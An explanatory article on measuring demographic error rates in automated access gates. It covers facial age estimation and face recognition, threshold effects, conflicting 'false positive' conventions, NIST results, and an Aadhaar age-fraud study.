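# Measuring error rates by demographic group in AI systems that control access

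## How an automated gate decides and the two ways it can be wrong

An automated gate is a computer system whose output decides whether a person gets access to a place, service, account or benefit. Many gates now work from a photograph of a face. A website estimates whether a visitor is old enough for adult material. A delivery app checks that the person holding the phone is the courier who signed up. A camera at a shop door compares each customer with a list of people the shop has banned. All of these systems make mistakes, and some make more with women than with men, or with people born in one region than in another. Measuring error rates by demographic group means counting the mistakes separately for each group, because a gate that works well on average can still work badly for some groups.

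People have to agree on what a mistake is before they can count mistakes, but vendors, testers and journalists use "false positive", one of the central terms, for opposite events.

### From a face to a decision

A classifier gives each case a numerical score. The operator sets a cut-off, called the threshold, and the decision is yes or no depending on which side of it the score falls.

For an age gate, the score is an estimated age in years. Developers train a neural network on photographs of people whose ages they know, and the network then estimates the age of a new face. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a test of six such algorithms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual rule. The operator picks a challenge age, T. Anyone with an estimated age of T or more goes through, and anyone below it has to prove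 their age another way, such as with an identity document. T is normally higher than the legal age, L. Where the legal age is 18, a threshold of 25 is common. This margin, called the age buffer, is needed because the estimates are noisy. In a one-minute phone video of one man, the estimates varied even while he sat nearly still, and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned.

Face recognition software determines whose face is in a photograph, so its score is a different kind of number. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the process. A neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called a feature vector or template, that relates to the person's identity. The software compares two templates and produces a similarity score on a scale that each vendor defines. If the score reaches the threshold, the system treats the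 two photographs as showing the same person.

One-to-one matching makes this comparison with a single claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone or presents a passport. One-to-many search compares a face with every entry on a stored list and returns those that meet the threshold. An office may open its door to anyone who matches its staff list, while a casino may stop anyone who matches its list of banned gamblers. A list of people to stop is called a watchlist. Some searches don't control access. For example, investigators may set the threshold to zero and ask for the 50 most similar faces, so the software always returns 50 and a person evaluates them.

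Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 keeps out more minors, but more adults have to show a passport. Raising the similarity threshold on a phone keeps out more impostors but locks out the owner more often. On a watchlist the effect is reversed, and a higher threshold means the gate stops fewer innocent people and lets in more banned people.

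### The two errors and their denominators

Set the truth about a person against the gate's decision and there are four possible results.

| | The gate lets the person through | The gate stops the person |
|---|---|---|
| **It should let this person through** | Correct admission | Wrongful refusal |
| **It should stop this person** | Wrongful admission | Correct refusal |

The right-hand column includes people the gate sends to a fallback, a second route such as showing an identity document. They may get in eventually, but the first check stopped them.

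Each error rate is a fraction, and its denominator is one row of the table:

- Wrongful admission rate = wrongful admissions ÷ all the people the gate should have stopped.
- Wrongful refusal rate = wrongful refusals ÷ all the people the gate should have let through.

Adding a thousand middle-aged adults to a test of an age gate will therefore improve its wrongful refusal rate without changing its wrongful admission rate. Precision, by contrast, has a column total as its denominator. It is the share of flagged people whom the gate flagged correctly. It depends on the base rate, the share of people arriving who belong to the class the gate looks for, so the same software can have high precision in one place and low precision in another. *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, from ACCS, a British body that certifies age checks, recommends publishing precision (also called positive predictive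 value) alongside the error rates.

Some checks end without a decision, perhaps because the image was unusable. NIST's *daon 001*, a report card on one age estimation algorithm, separately lists failures to process, the share of images for which the algorithm produced no age. An adult who gets no answer still isn't let in, so an audit that leaves out these cases will understate how often the system keeps adults out.

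The technical literature has its own names for the rates, and they differ from gate to gate.

| Gate | Technical name | What the tester counts | Divided by | Result for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age estimation | False positive rate (NIST's usage) | People under L with an estimated age of T or more | Everyone tested who is under L | Wrongful admission |
| Age estimation | False negative rate (NIST's usage) | People of L or over with an estimated age below T | Everyone tested who is L or over | Wrongful refusal |
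| One-to-one matching | False match rate | Different-person pairs that the system accepts | All different-person pairs | Wrongful admission |
| One-to-one matching | False non-match rate | Same-person pairs that the system rejects | All same-person pairs | Wrongful refusal |
| Watchlist search | False positive identification rate | Searches for people not on the list that still return a match | All searches for people not on the list | Wrongful refusal |
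| Watchlist search | False negative identification rate | Searches for people on the list that fail to find them | All searches for people on the list | Wrongful admission |

In the age rows, the legal age L determines whether a person is eligible, and the challenge age T determines whether the gate admits them. Suppose L is 18 and T is 25. Even if the algorithm estimates a 22-year-old's age exactly, the gate wrongly refuses her. Hanaoka and colleagues considered discounting such cases, on the argument that people just over the legal age should expect to show a document. They rejected the idea because the buffer between L and T is there only to make up for the technology's imprecision.

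The matching and search rates also have different units. A false match rate is a share of pairs, while a false positive identification rate is a share of searches. Each search for an innocent passer-by carries one chance of a false match for every face on the list. If the comparisons were independent, a false match rate of f and a list of N faces would produce a false positive identification rate of 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at one in 100,000 and 1,000 faces on the list, about one search in 100 would produce a false match. Real comparisons are not independent, and some search software skips many of them, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why a low false match rate is weak evidence that a shop's watchlist will rarely flag innocent people.

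### What "false positive" means depends on who is speaking

A positive result means that a test detects its target, which in an age check can be either adults or children. NIST's definition makes adults the target, so a false positive is a minor who passes as an adult. The 2026 settlement between US states and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the term the same way. *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that its goals for false positive rates concern minors whom the system identifies as over 18. By contrast, in CaraComp's *Age Verification Failures* (2026), a news article from a seller of face recognition software, an adult wrongly flagged as a child "is called a false positive".

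What NIST counts as a positive depends on the task. In its test for child online safety, the positives are 13- to 16-year-olds, and Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* quotes a false positive rate for children aged 8 to 12, so neither group includes adults.

Yoti, a British company that sells age estimation, counts a true positive when its software correctly estimates that someone is under a given age. Yoti's *Age Estimation White Paper* (2023) gives the example of an 18-year-old correctly estimated to be under 25. In a shop where the legal age is 18, that customer is old enough to buy, and under NIST's definitions the same result is a false negative. Yoti's *Facial Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) still reports this kind of true positive rate for 13- to 17-year-olds.

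Using both conventions together can mislead readers. Biometric Update's *Yoti confirms compliance for MyFace liveness tool with iBeta PAD retests* reports two of Yoti's figures for 13- to 17-year-olds: a true positive rate of 99.4 per cent for those correctly estimated as under 21, and a false positive rate of 6 in 1,000 for those estimated as over 21. Under the textbook definitions, these rates would have separate denominators, one covering the people the test should find and the other covering everyone else. Here both rates describe the same group. Out of every 1,000 teenagers, 994 were estimated as under 21 and 6 as over 21. Neither figure includes any adults, so the 99.4 per cent is not the share of adults let through.

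Even specialists can mix up the direction of an error. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) write of fears that minors will get through if the software underestimates their age, but an overestimate would let them in.

In face recognition, a false positive always means that the software has mistaken one person for another. On a phone, this error admits an impostor, but on a watchlist, it stops an innocent person. The terms "wrongful admission" and "wrongful refusal" avoid this ambiguity because they describe what happens to the person at the gate, whatever the software was designed to detect.

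### Who bears each error

When an age gate meant to keep children out wrongly admits one, the child can see pornography or buy alcohol, and the operator may have broken the law. Other age gates are meant to keep adults out. Hanaoka and colleagues mention entry to a teen chat room, where wrongly admitting an adult puts the teenagers inside at risk.

Wrongful refusal at an 18-plus gate falls mainly on adults who are inside the age buffer or look as if they are. Most can eventually get through, but doing so takes time and personal data. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account that the system predicts may belong to someone under 18 stays active but may move to a version for teenagers, and the user receives a prompt to verify their age. Verification can involve an official ID or a selfie video. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many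 misjudged adults object more to giving up personal details to correct somebody else's mistake than to the mistake itself. The burden varies from person to person. Lueks and colleagues cite a survey in which two-thirds of Americans were uncomfortable uploading a government ID to social media companies. They also point out that a system requiring formal ID can wrongly block people who have none, and those people can't use ID verification to correct a wrongful refusal.

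In one-to-one matching, Grother and colleagues class wrongful refusal as an inconvenience. A phone stays locked or a traveller waits at the border, and a second attempt usually works. That classification seems fair for a phone with a passcode, but less fair for a courier whose app demands a matching selfie before each shift. If the match keeps failing, the courier loses the day's pay and possibly the account. Wrongful admission mostly harms someone who is absent, such as the owner of the phone or bank account that the impostor opens, along with the organisation that relied on the check. So if the software more readily confuses members of one group with each other, their accounts are easier to break into, even if none of them ever has trouble logging in.

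When a gate uses a watchlist, the person it wrongly refuses never asked to be checked. If the camera confuses a shopper with a known thief, a guard makes her leave in front of her neighbours. She cannot simply try again, as the owner of a phone can, and she may not know that a search took place. Grother and colleagues warn that in visa fraud checks or surveillance, a false match could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation. Wrongful admission lets a banned gambler back into the casino, which harms the casino and benefits the gambler, so a group with a high rate of this error is at an advantage.

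### Why overall accuracy hides all of this

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In an invented example, an age gate screens 1,000 visitors from each of two groups, and each group has 900 adults and 100 minors.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults wrongly refused | 90 of 900 (10%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Minors wrongly admitted | 10 of 100 (10%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| All errors | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
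| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The gate is equally accurate for both groups, but it turns away adults in group A twice as often as adults in group B, and it lets in more than half of group B's minors. A gate that let everyone in would also be 90 per cent accurate, because its only errors would be admitting the 100 minors.

Grother and colleagues complain that academic papers and press coverage often discuss accuracy without naming the error they mean. They want testers to report both error rates for each group at the system's operating threshold, since most systems run at a single fixed one. One rate alone is not enough, because an age gate could avoid all wrongful admissions by refusing everyone. ACCS calls the common practice of stating only the false positive rate inadequate.

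Age estimation is usually summarised by the mean absolute error, which is the average size, in years, of the gap between estimated and true age. ACCS also finds this figure inadequate on its own, because it ignores whether the estimates are too high or too low. Suppose the legal age is 18, there is no buffer, and two algorithms each have a mean absolute error of three years. If the first underestimates every age by three years, it refuses adults of 18, 19 and 20 and admits no minors, while if the second overestimates every age by three years, it admits every 15-, 16- and 17-year-old and refuses no adults.

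## Measuring age estimation at the threshold

An age gate makes a mistake only when an estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold. If the challenge age is 25 and the software estimates that a 15-year-old is 20, the estimate is five years too high, but the gate still stops her. If it estimates that a 17-year-old is 25, he gets in. The mean absolute error averages both errors with those for 50-year-olds who would pass either way. Hanaoka and colleagues, like ACCS, find this measure inadequate for judging age checks.

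The August 2025 edition of their report covers 33 algorithms, each labelled with its developer's name and a serial number. For girls aged 14 to 17, innovatrics-001 and yoti-001 have the same mean absolute error, 3.4 years, but at a threshold of 25 innovatrics-001 would admit 2.4 per cent of the girls and yoti-001 would admit 9.0 per cent. The two measures sometimes rank algorithms in opposite orders. A website choosing between yoti-003 and nominder-001 by mean absolute error on the same photographs would pick yoti-003 (3.1 years against 3.9), which would admit 5.6 per cent of the girls, compared with 2.1 per cent for nominder-001.

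The alternative is to count errors at the threshold itself, one age at a time. NIST's *bynn_000* (2026), a report card on another age estimation algorithm, uses a convenient notation:

- FPR(x, y) is the share of x-year-olds whose estimated age is y or more.
- FNR(x, y) is the share of x-year-olds whose estimated age is below y.

For an 18-plus gate with a challenge age of 25, FPR(17, 25) is the wrongful admission rate for 17-year-olds and FNR(22, 25) is the wrongful refusal rate for 22-year-olds. An audit calculates both rates for each demographic group. Each rate covers a single age because wrongful admissions rise steeply with age. At a threshold of 25, regula-000 admits 0.1 per cent of 14-year-olds and 2.4 per cent of 17-year-olds, so a single rate for "under-18s" depends on how many people of each age the tester included.

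The audit also has to record whether an estimate equal to the threshold passes. NIST let developers submit a separate function that returns only yes or no. Unissey, a French developer, submitted one that passed only people estimated to be above the threshold, while NIST's rule passes anyone estimated to be at or above it. Unissey's software estimates age in whole years, so "above 25" meant 26 or more. Hanaoka and colleagues report that this difference alone cut the wrongful admission rate for girls aged 14 to 17 from 12.7 to 7.4 per cent.

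### NIST's test and its results from 2024 to 2026

The age estimation track of NIST's Face Analysis Technology Evaluation is the main public source of such rates. The track has no closing date, and developers anywhere can submit software for free, though each developer must wait four months between submissions.

NIST runs the software on about 11.5 million photographs that US agencies took in the course of their work. About 6.2 million show visa applicants in Mexico, 2.7 million show travellers at the border, and 1.5 million are police mugshots. The remaining 1.1 million, which NIST calls the application photographs, come from interviews at immigration offices in the United States. They have good lighting and a plain background, nobody wears glasses, and the people come from more than 100 countries. For its demographic results, NIST uses 34 of those countries, sorted into six regions: East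 Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South Asia and South East Asia. It divides each region by sex, which gives twelve groups. NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity because the records don't contain ethnicity.

The headline figure in NIST's Challenge 25 test is FPR(17, 25), averaged over the twelve groups with equal weight. It covers only 17-year-olds, the hardest minors to detect. Other tables in the same report pool ages 14 to 17, which gives lower rates. For example, incode-000 has a headline rate of 4.7 per cent, but its pooled rates are 0.6 per cent for boys and 3.3 per cent for girls. Both sets of figures are called Challenge 25, so a buyer comparing two vendors' claims needs to check which ages each one covers.

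In May 2024 the headline rates of the first six algorithms ran from 0.047 plus or minus 0.017 for Incode to 0.353 plus or minus 0.036 for Neurotechnology, and from 0.130 to 0.330 on lower-quality border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. By October 2024 the French company Idemia had the lowest rate, 0.024 plus or minus 0.011, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best result as of May 2026 was 0.017 plus or minus 0.010, from the German company Dermalog.

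Most of the improvement at the top came in 2024, and the margins for Idemia and Dermalog overlap. Dermalog's previous entry, further down the table, had a rate of 0.152, so the company went from admitting about one 17-year-old in seven to about one in sixty with a single new version. In the August 2025 edition, the best algorithm admitted 1.9 per cent of 17-year-olds and the worst 52 per cent, so no single error rate usefully describes facial age estimation as a category.

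### Gaps by sex and region of birth

In the application photographs, girls aged 14 to 17 get past the threshold more often than boys of the same age with 30 of the 33 algorithms. The exceptions are both Neurotechnology entries and the one from Daon. For idemia-002, one of the most accurate algorithms, the rate is 0.9 per cent for girls and 0.2 per cent for boys. For yoti-003, it is 5.6 per cent for girls and 0.8 per cent for boys.

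Software that estimates women as slightly older than men of the same age would refuse fewer adult women. The Onfido algorithm, which the identity company Entrust submitted in 2026, fits that pattern, with a false negative rate of 0.060 for females and 0.128 for males, according to Biometric Update. The direction may not hold at every age, so a sex gap measured over all adults is a poor guide to the gap at 17. A 2014 NIST study found that the software of the time tended to underestimate the ages of adult women.

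Region of birth affects error rates as much as sex does, and the two interact. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds in six of the twelve groups that each algorithm would admit at a threshold of 25, according to the August 2025 edition.

| Algorithm | East African girls | East African boys | East Asian girls | East Asian boys | Eastern European girls | Eastern European boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
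| idemia-002 | 3% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 3% | 0% |
| innovatrics-001 | 17% | 2% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2% | 0% |
| yoti-003 | 11% | 1.2% | 12% | 2.0% | 5% | 0.6% |
| dermalog-002 | 11% | 7% | 29% | 5.4% | 31% | 6% |
| neurotechnology-000 | 39% | 76% | 24% | 36% | 12% | 6% |

No group has the highest error rate with every algorithm. With innovatrics-001, East African girls have the highest rate, at 17 per cent, which is more than three times the algorithm's headline figure of 4.8 per cent. With dermalog-002, girls from Eastern Europe and East Asia have the highest rates. The oldest Neurotechnology entry admits East African boys about twice as often as East African girls, so a table by sex alone or by region alone would hide its worst failures. Hanaoka and colleagues expect this variation because developers train on their own collections of faces, each with different gaps. Nobody can therefore predict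 from one product's results which group will have the highest error rate with another.

The zeros mean only that no boy in the sample passed, and some of these samples are small. The smallest group of 17-year-olds, West African boys, has 316 photographs.

A new version of the software can lower the error rate for some groups but not others. Between Neurotechnology's first and second entries, the rate fell from 84 to 10 per cent for West African boys and from 76 to 12 per cent for East African boys, but went from 36 to 37 per cent for East Asian boys. An operator therefore has to measure every group again after each update.

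Biometric Update reports that disparities are falling among the newest algorithms, based partly on average errors. Its article *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that an algorithm from the American company ROC has the lowest mean absolute error yet for West Africans, 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. This is progress, but mean absolute error doesn't measure how many West African 17-year-olds would get past a threshold of 25.

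### What the age buffer costs adults

The May 2024 edition of NIST's report lists the challenge age each of the first six algorithms would need to keep the error rate for 17-year-olds below a chosen target. For a target of 5 per cent, Incode needed a challenge age of 25 and Neurotechnology 30. For 1 per cent, they needed 29 and 33, which are 11 and 15 years above the legal age. A sensible way to set a buffer is to decide which error rate is tolerable (some laws and settlements now fix one) and then find the threshold that achieves it. Setting every product to the customary 25 gives very different levels of protection.

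The buffer means that even a perfect estimator would refuse some adults. With a threshold of 25, it would refuse everyone aged 18 to 24, or seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71. If adults of every age in that range arrived equally often, it would refuse 13 per cent of them. Hanaoka and colleagues calculate this share for real algorithms, calling it "inconvenience", and it can be compared with the rates for 17-year-olds.

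| | 17-year-olds admitted at 25 | Adults refused at 25 | 17-year-olds admitted at 28 | Adults refused at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect estimator | 0% | 13.0% | 0% | 18.5% |
| regula-000 | 2.4% | 12.6% | 0.5% | 19.0% |
| yoti-003 | 6.7% | 9.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% |
| viante-000 | 37.3% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

In the last row, viante-000 refuses only 3.6 per cent of adults at a threshold of 25 because it overestimates young people's ages. The same error lets through more than a third of 17-year-olds, so a wrongful refusal rate below the perfect estimator's is a warning sign. The table also shows why a better algorithm does little for a 20-year-old. Almost all the refusals at this threshold come from the buffer itself, so adults gain only if the operator uses the improved accuracy to lower the threshold.

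NIST's report also combines the wrongful admission rates for different ages into one number, "ineffectiveness":

I(T) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ FPR(i, T) ÷ Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of the population aged i, and pᵢ is the chance that someone of that age tries to get in. NIST intends older teenagers to count for more, and assumes that 60 per cent of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1 per cent of 13-year-olds. The published scores do not match these weights. At a threshold of 25, neurotechnology-000 admits 20.0, 23.1, 29.3 and 35.3 per cent of people aged 14, 15, 16 and 17. With the stated weights and equal numbers at each age, its score should be about 0.32. The report gives 0.220, which is the result if the weights are reversed, so that a 14-year-old counts 20 times as much as a 17-year-old. Reversing the weights also reproduces the scores for other algorithms, including incode-000, for which the report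 gives 0.012 and the stated weights give 0.039. The formula is still useful to an operator who knows the ages of the people who try to get in, but the rates by exact age are safer to quote than NIST's ineffectiveness scores.

### Three thresholds in India's identity system

An access system can also check for people who are too young for a pension or too old for an exemption meant for small children. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, tested age estimation for both purposes on photographs from Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Aadhaar holds about 1.5 billion identities, and many services rely on its recorded dates of birth. Government auditors found 57,394 people under 60 drawing old-age pensions.

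The study's software, SwinAge, estimates an applicant's age from the enrolment photograph, and the system compares this estimate with the age the applicant declared. The thresholds that matter are 5, 18 and 60. Children under 5 enrol without fingerprints or iris scans, so an older person might claim to be under 5. People gain adult rights at 18 and can claim benefits for the elderly at 60.

The researchers trained the software on 1.45 million images and tested it on 283,515 others, from 192,096 people. Its mean absolute error was 2.94 years, lower than that of three general-purpose AI models on the same images. But when the researchers applied the threshold of 60 exactly, the software classified 21.4 per cent of people aged 60 and over as under 60.

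The team also tested a margin around the threshold. People whose estimates fall within the margin go to a document check, so an estimate counts as an error only if it is on the wrong side of the threshold by more than the margin. One version sets the margin at a tenth of the threshold age, and the other uses the smallest margin that keeps wrongful admissions at or below 1 per cent. In the table, "admitted" means the software accepts someone who doesn't qualify, and "refused" means it rejects someone who does.

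| Threshold | No margin | Margin of a tenth | Margin for 1% wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 1.47% admitted, 4.95% refused | 0.5 years: 0.77% admitted, 2.13% refused | 0.3 years: 3.00% refused |
| 18 and over | 5.67% admitted, 2.35% refused | 1.8 years: 2.15% admitted, 0.78% refused | 2.9 years: 0.38% refused |
| 60 and over | 2.59% admitted, 21.39% refused | 6.0 years: 0.17% admitted, 3.59% refused | 2.7 years: 11.04% refused |

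The average error is 2.94 years, but the mean absolute error varies widely near the three thresholds: 0.75 years for children up to 5, 2.07 years for people aged 15 to 20, and 3.76 years for those aged 55 to 65. Small children's ages are easy to estimate because their faces change quickly, so including them lowers the overall average without making the estimates for older people more accurate.

The margins help less than they appear to in the table. With a six-year margin, the refusal rate at 60 drops from 21.39 to 3.59 per cent, but under the study's definitions the difference consists of people whose estimated ages lie between 54 and 60. These people, nearly 18 per cent of those aged 60 and over, still have to produce documents. The last column is also somewhat optimistic because, as the team acknowledges, it chose those margins using the test images.

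The 5.67 per cent rate at the threshold of 18 looks low for a similar reason. Its denominator is everyone under 18, including toddlers, whom software would not mistake for adults. The rate among 16- and 17-year-olds must be considerably higher, and Athar and colleagues note that their rates would rise if they restricted the ages as NIST does.

SwinAge only flags cases for an operator to review, and the enrolment goes ahead in the meantime, so a flag has limited consequences. A threshold of ten years between declared and estimated age would flag 1.5 per cent of the test images, and a threshold of five years would flag 19.5 per cent. All these figures use the declared age as the true age, and some declared ages may be false.

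The mean absolute error is 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women, with the widest gaps between ages 15 and 20. Athar and colleagues say that a difference of 0.3 years doesn't show who comes to harm, and that an audit should compare how often each sex goes to manual review. The paper doesn't make that comparison. Its error rates at the thresholds combine men and women, so it doesn't show whether women over 60 face more checks than men.

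### Why young people look older to the software and old people younger

The refusal rate at 60 is high because SwinAge systematically underestimates the age of older people. Its estimates are on average 2.23 years too low for people aged 60 and over, and 0.30 years too high for people under 20. Athar and colleagues found the same pattern in all six public photograph collections for which they report these errors. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the estimates were 5.8 years too high for the young and 8.8 years too low for the old.

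This pull towards the middle follows from how estimators learn. A photograph rarely pins down an age. Suppose a certain kind of face belongs to people anywhere from 15 to 25 in the training data. The guess that minimises the squared error is the average age of those people, perhaps 20. It is right for the set as a whole, too high for the 15-year-olds and too low for the 25-year-olds. Across all ages, the average estimate for people of true age y is roughly

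μ + r²(y − μ)

where μ is the average age in the training data and r² is the share of the variation in age that the software can read from a face. With an average age of 35 and r² of 0.95 (both invented), 17-year-olds come out at 17.9 on average and 65-year-olds at 63.5. SwinAge has an additional problem at the top, because its training data stop at 75 and the estimates bunch up below that limit.

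The pull toward the average increases wrongful admissions at an 18-plus gate and wrongful refusals at a 60-plus gate. It can also create a gap between groups. If the software gets less information about age from one group's faces, so that r² is 0.90 for them, it estimates that group's 17-year-olds to be 18.8, almost a year older than its estimate for other 17-year-olds. This can happen without anyone building in a bias against the group, because the software relies more on the average when its estimates are less certain.

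### One threshold, two groups

An invented example shows what such a shift does at the gate. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 years. In group A the estimates are right on average. In group B they are 1.5 years too high. The chance that a person of age x has an estimate of at least T is

1 − Φ((T − x − b) ÷ 3)

where b is the group's bias, 0 or 1.5, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a 17-year-old in group A and a threshold of 25, the estimate has to be 8 years too high. That is 2.67 standard deviations, which happens 0.4 per cent of the time. In group B an error of 6.5 years on top of the bias is enough, and the chance is 1.5 per cent.

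| Threshold | 17-year-old admitted, A | 17-year-old admitted, B | Gap | B ÷ A | 22-year-old refused, A | 22-year-old refused, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 57% | 20 points | 1.5 | 9% | 3% |
| 21 | 9% | 20% | 11 points | 2.2 | 37% | 20% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1 point | about 4 | 84% | 69% |

As the threshold rises, the difference between the rates at which the two groups' minors get in shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 1, while the ratio of those rates grows from 1.5 to about 4. A vendor could truthfully report that a buffer almost eliminates the difference, and a critic of the same system could report that, with the buffer, group B's minors are about four times as likely to get in as group A's.

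The higher threshold causes more young adults to be refused. A 22-year-old in group A has a 9 per cent chance of being refused at a threshold of 18 and an 84 per cent chance at 25. In group B, the chance rises from 3 to 69 per cent. The estimates are accurate for group A, so its minors are better protected than group B's, but its young adults are refused more often.

The average error shows almost none of this. It is 2.4 years for group A and 2.7 years for group B. That 0.3-year gap is the same size as the gap between men and women in the Aadhaar study, though the cause there may be different.

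NIST's measurements support part of the example. When the threshold rises from 25 to 28, the gap in percentage points between girls and boys aged 14 to 17 shrinks for 32 of the 33 algorithms. The ratio is less predictable, growing from 1.8 to 2.7 for roc-000, as in the example, but falling from 7 to just under 5 for yoti-003.

The likely reason is that very large errors are more common than they would be on a bell curve. For girls aged 14 to 17, idemia-002 has a mean absolute error of 1.9 years. If those errors followed an unbiased bell curve, about 4 in 10,000 girls of 17 would get past a threshold of 25. NIST found about 90 in 10,000, even though its group included younger girls, who pass less often. A wrongful admission rate calculated from a vendor's average error will therefore tend to be far too low. The only reliable way to find the rate is to run the software on enough 17-year-olds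 and count how many pass.

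## Measuring face recognition across groups at one threshold

Testing age estimation requires one photograph of each person and their known age. Face recognition software scores pairs of photographs, so testers must also choose which pairs to use.

False match rates are measured on pairs of different people, and they depend heavily on how those pairs are chosen. A random pair often combines an old man with a young woman, and software rarely confuses those two. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race gave false match rates about 100 times as high as random pairing did. Someone travelling on a stolen passport would choose one whose owner looks similar, so random pairs make a gate seem safer than it is. The results in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's running table of group error rates, are based on pairs of different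 people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth.

### Why the threshold has to stay fixed

NIST then sets one threshold per algorithm for each type of error. For false matches, it picks the threshold at which the algorithm wrongly accepts 3 in 100,000 pairs across all groups together. At that threshold, it calculates the false match rate separately for 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. For false non-matches, it uses a stricter threshold, at which the algorithm wrongly accepts 1 in 100,000 pairs, and compares airport immigration photographs with good portraits of the same people.

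Testing every group at the same threshold reflects how face recognition is used. Nearly all deployed systems have a single threshold, because the software usually can't adjust it to the person in the photograph. Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies don't account for this. Those studies set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same false match rate, and then compare false non-match rates.

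Suppose that similarity scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each type of pair in each group. Pairs of images of different people score 0 on average in group A and 1 in group B, and pairs of images of the same person score 7 on average in both groups.

| | Group A, threshold 4 | Group B, threshold 4 | Group B, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 3 in 100,000 | 135 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
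| False non-match rate | 0.13% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

A real system would use a threshold of 4 for everyone. Members of group B would be about 43 times as likely as members of group A to pass as one another, and no more likely to be locked out. A study that gave group B its own threshold of 5 would get both results wrong for this system, because it would find equal false match rates and 17 times as many lock-outs in group B.

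The example also shows why false match rates can differ so much between groups. Operators set the threshold far into the upper tail of the scores for pairs of different people. The curve falls steeply there, so a modest increase in one group's scores multiplies its false matches many times.

### NIST's 2019 study

Much of the early debate about bias in face recognition drew on two studies that found poor accuracy for Black women. Grother and colleagues point out that those studies tested software that guesses a person's sex, which works differently from software that recognises individuals. For their own 2019 study of recognition, they ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. The mugshot records include race. For the other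 collections, the researchers used country of birth instead, limited to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

False match rates often differed tenfold between groups, and sometimes more than a hundredfold. In the immigration application photographs, rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women's rates were usually two to five times men's, and children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

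False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and no group always had the highest rate. The choice of algorithm mattered more, as overall rates ranged from below 0.5 per cent to above 10 per cent. Choosing a poor algorithm therefore makes lock-outs more common in every group and usually widens the gaps between groups.

Some algorithms did not follow the pattern in false matches. Several from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. In one-to-many search, Grother and colleagues could not detect a gap in some products, including those from Idemia and the Japanese company NEC, whose algorithm was the most accurate they had tested on many measures.

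*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), a report by the American think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, treats the exceptions as the main lesson and bases its argument on the 17 most accurate one-to-one algorithms. At thresholds giving white men a false match rate of 0.01 per cent, more than half had rates of 0.03 per cent or less for Black men, Asian men and white women. At another threshold, seven of the top algorithms had no gap between those four groups. This is good evidence that large gaps are avoidable. But 0.03 per cent is still three times 0.01 per cent, and the figures leave out Black and Asian women, for whom the effects of race and sex combine. The algorithm a buyer gets also may not be one of the seven.

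### The gaps since 2019

Large gaps between groups persist in newer software, including the best. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that with the top-performing algorithm as of March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This ratio compares two extremes, so most pairs of groups will differ by less. NIST also publishes single-number summaries that cover every group.

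Grother and colleagues had expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps in error rates between groups. The absolute gaps probably are smaller, but the ratios may not be. They also noted that developers enter NIST's tests mainly to lower their false non-match rates. An algorithm can rank first on that measure while its false matches stay concentrated in a few groups, so a buyer can't infer from a high rank that it treats groups evenly.

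The size of the gaps between groups also varies widely by product. NIST's December 2025 *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, which covers one-to-many search, includes one example with a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the gaps persisted in the September 2026 one-to-one results.

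### What causes each error

False matches and false non-matches seem to have different causes. Grother and colleagues did not try to explain their results in the 2019 study, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

One proposed cause of false matches is training data. A network trained on few faces from a group may learn features that separate members of that group poorly, and so give pairs of different people scores that are too high. The best evidence is that Chinese algorithms processed the same photographs as the others but produced the opposite result for East Asian faces, which would be odd if those faces were inherently hard to tell apart. This evidence is incomplete because the researchers used the developer's location as a stand-in for the training data, which they did not examine.

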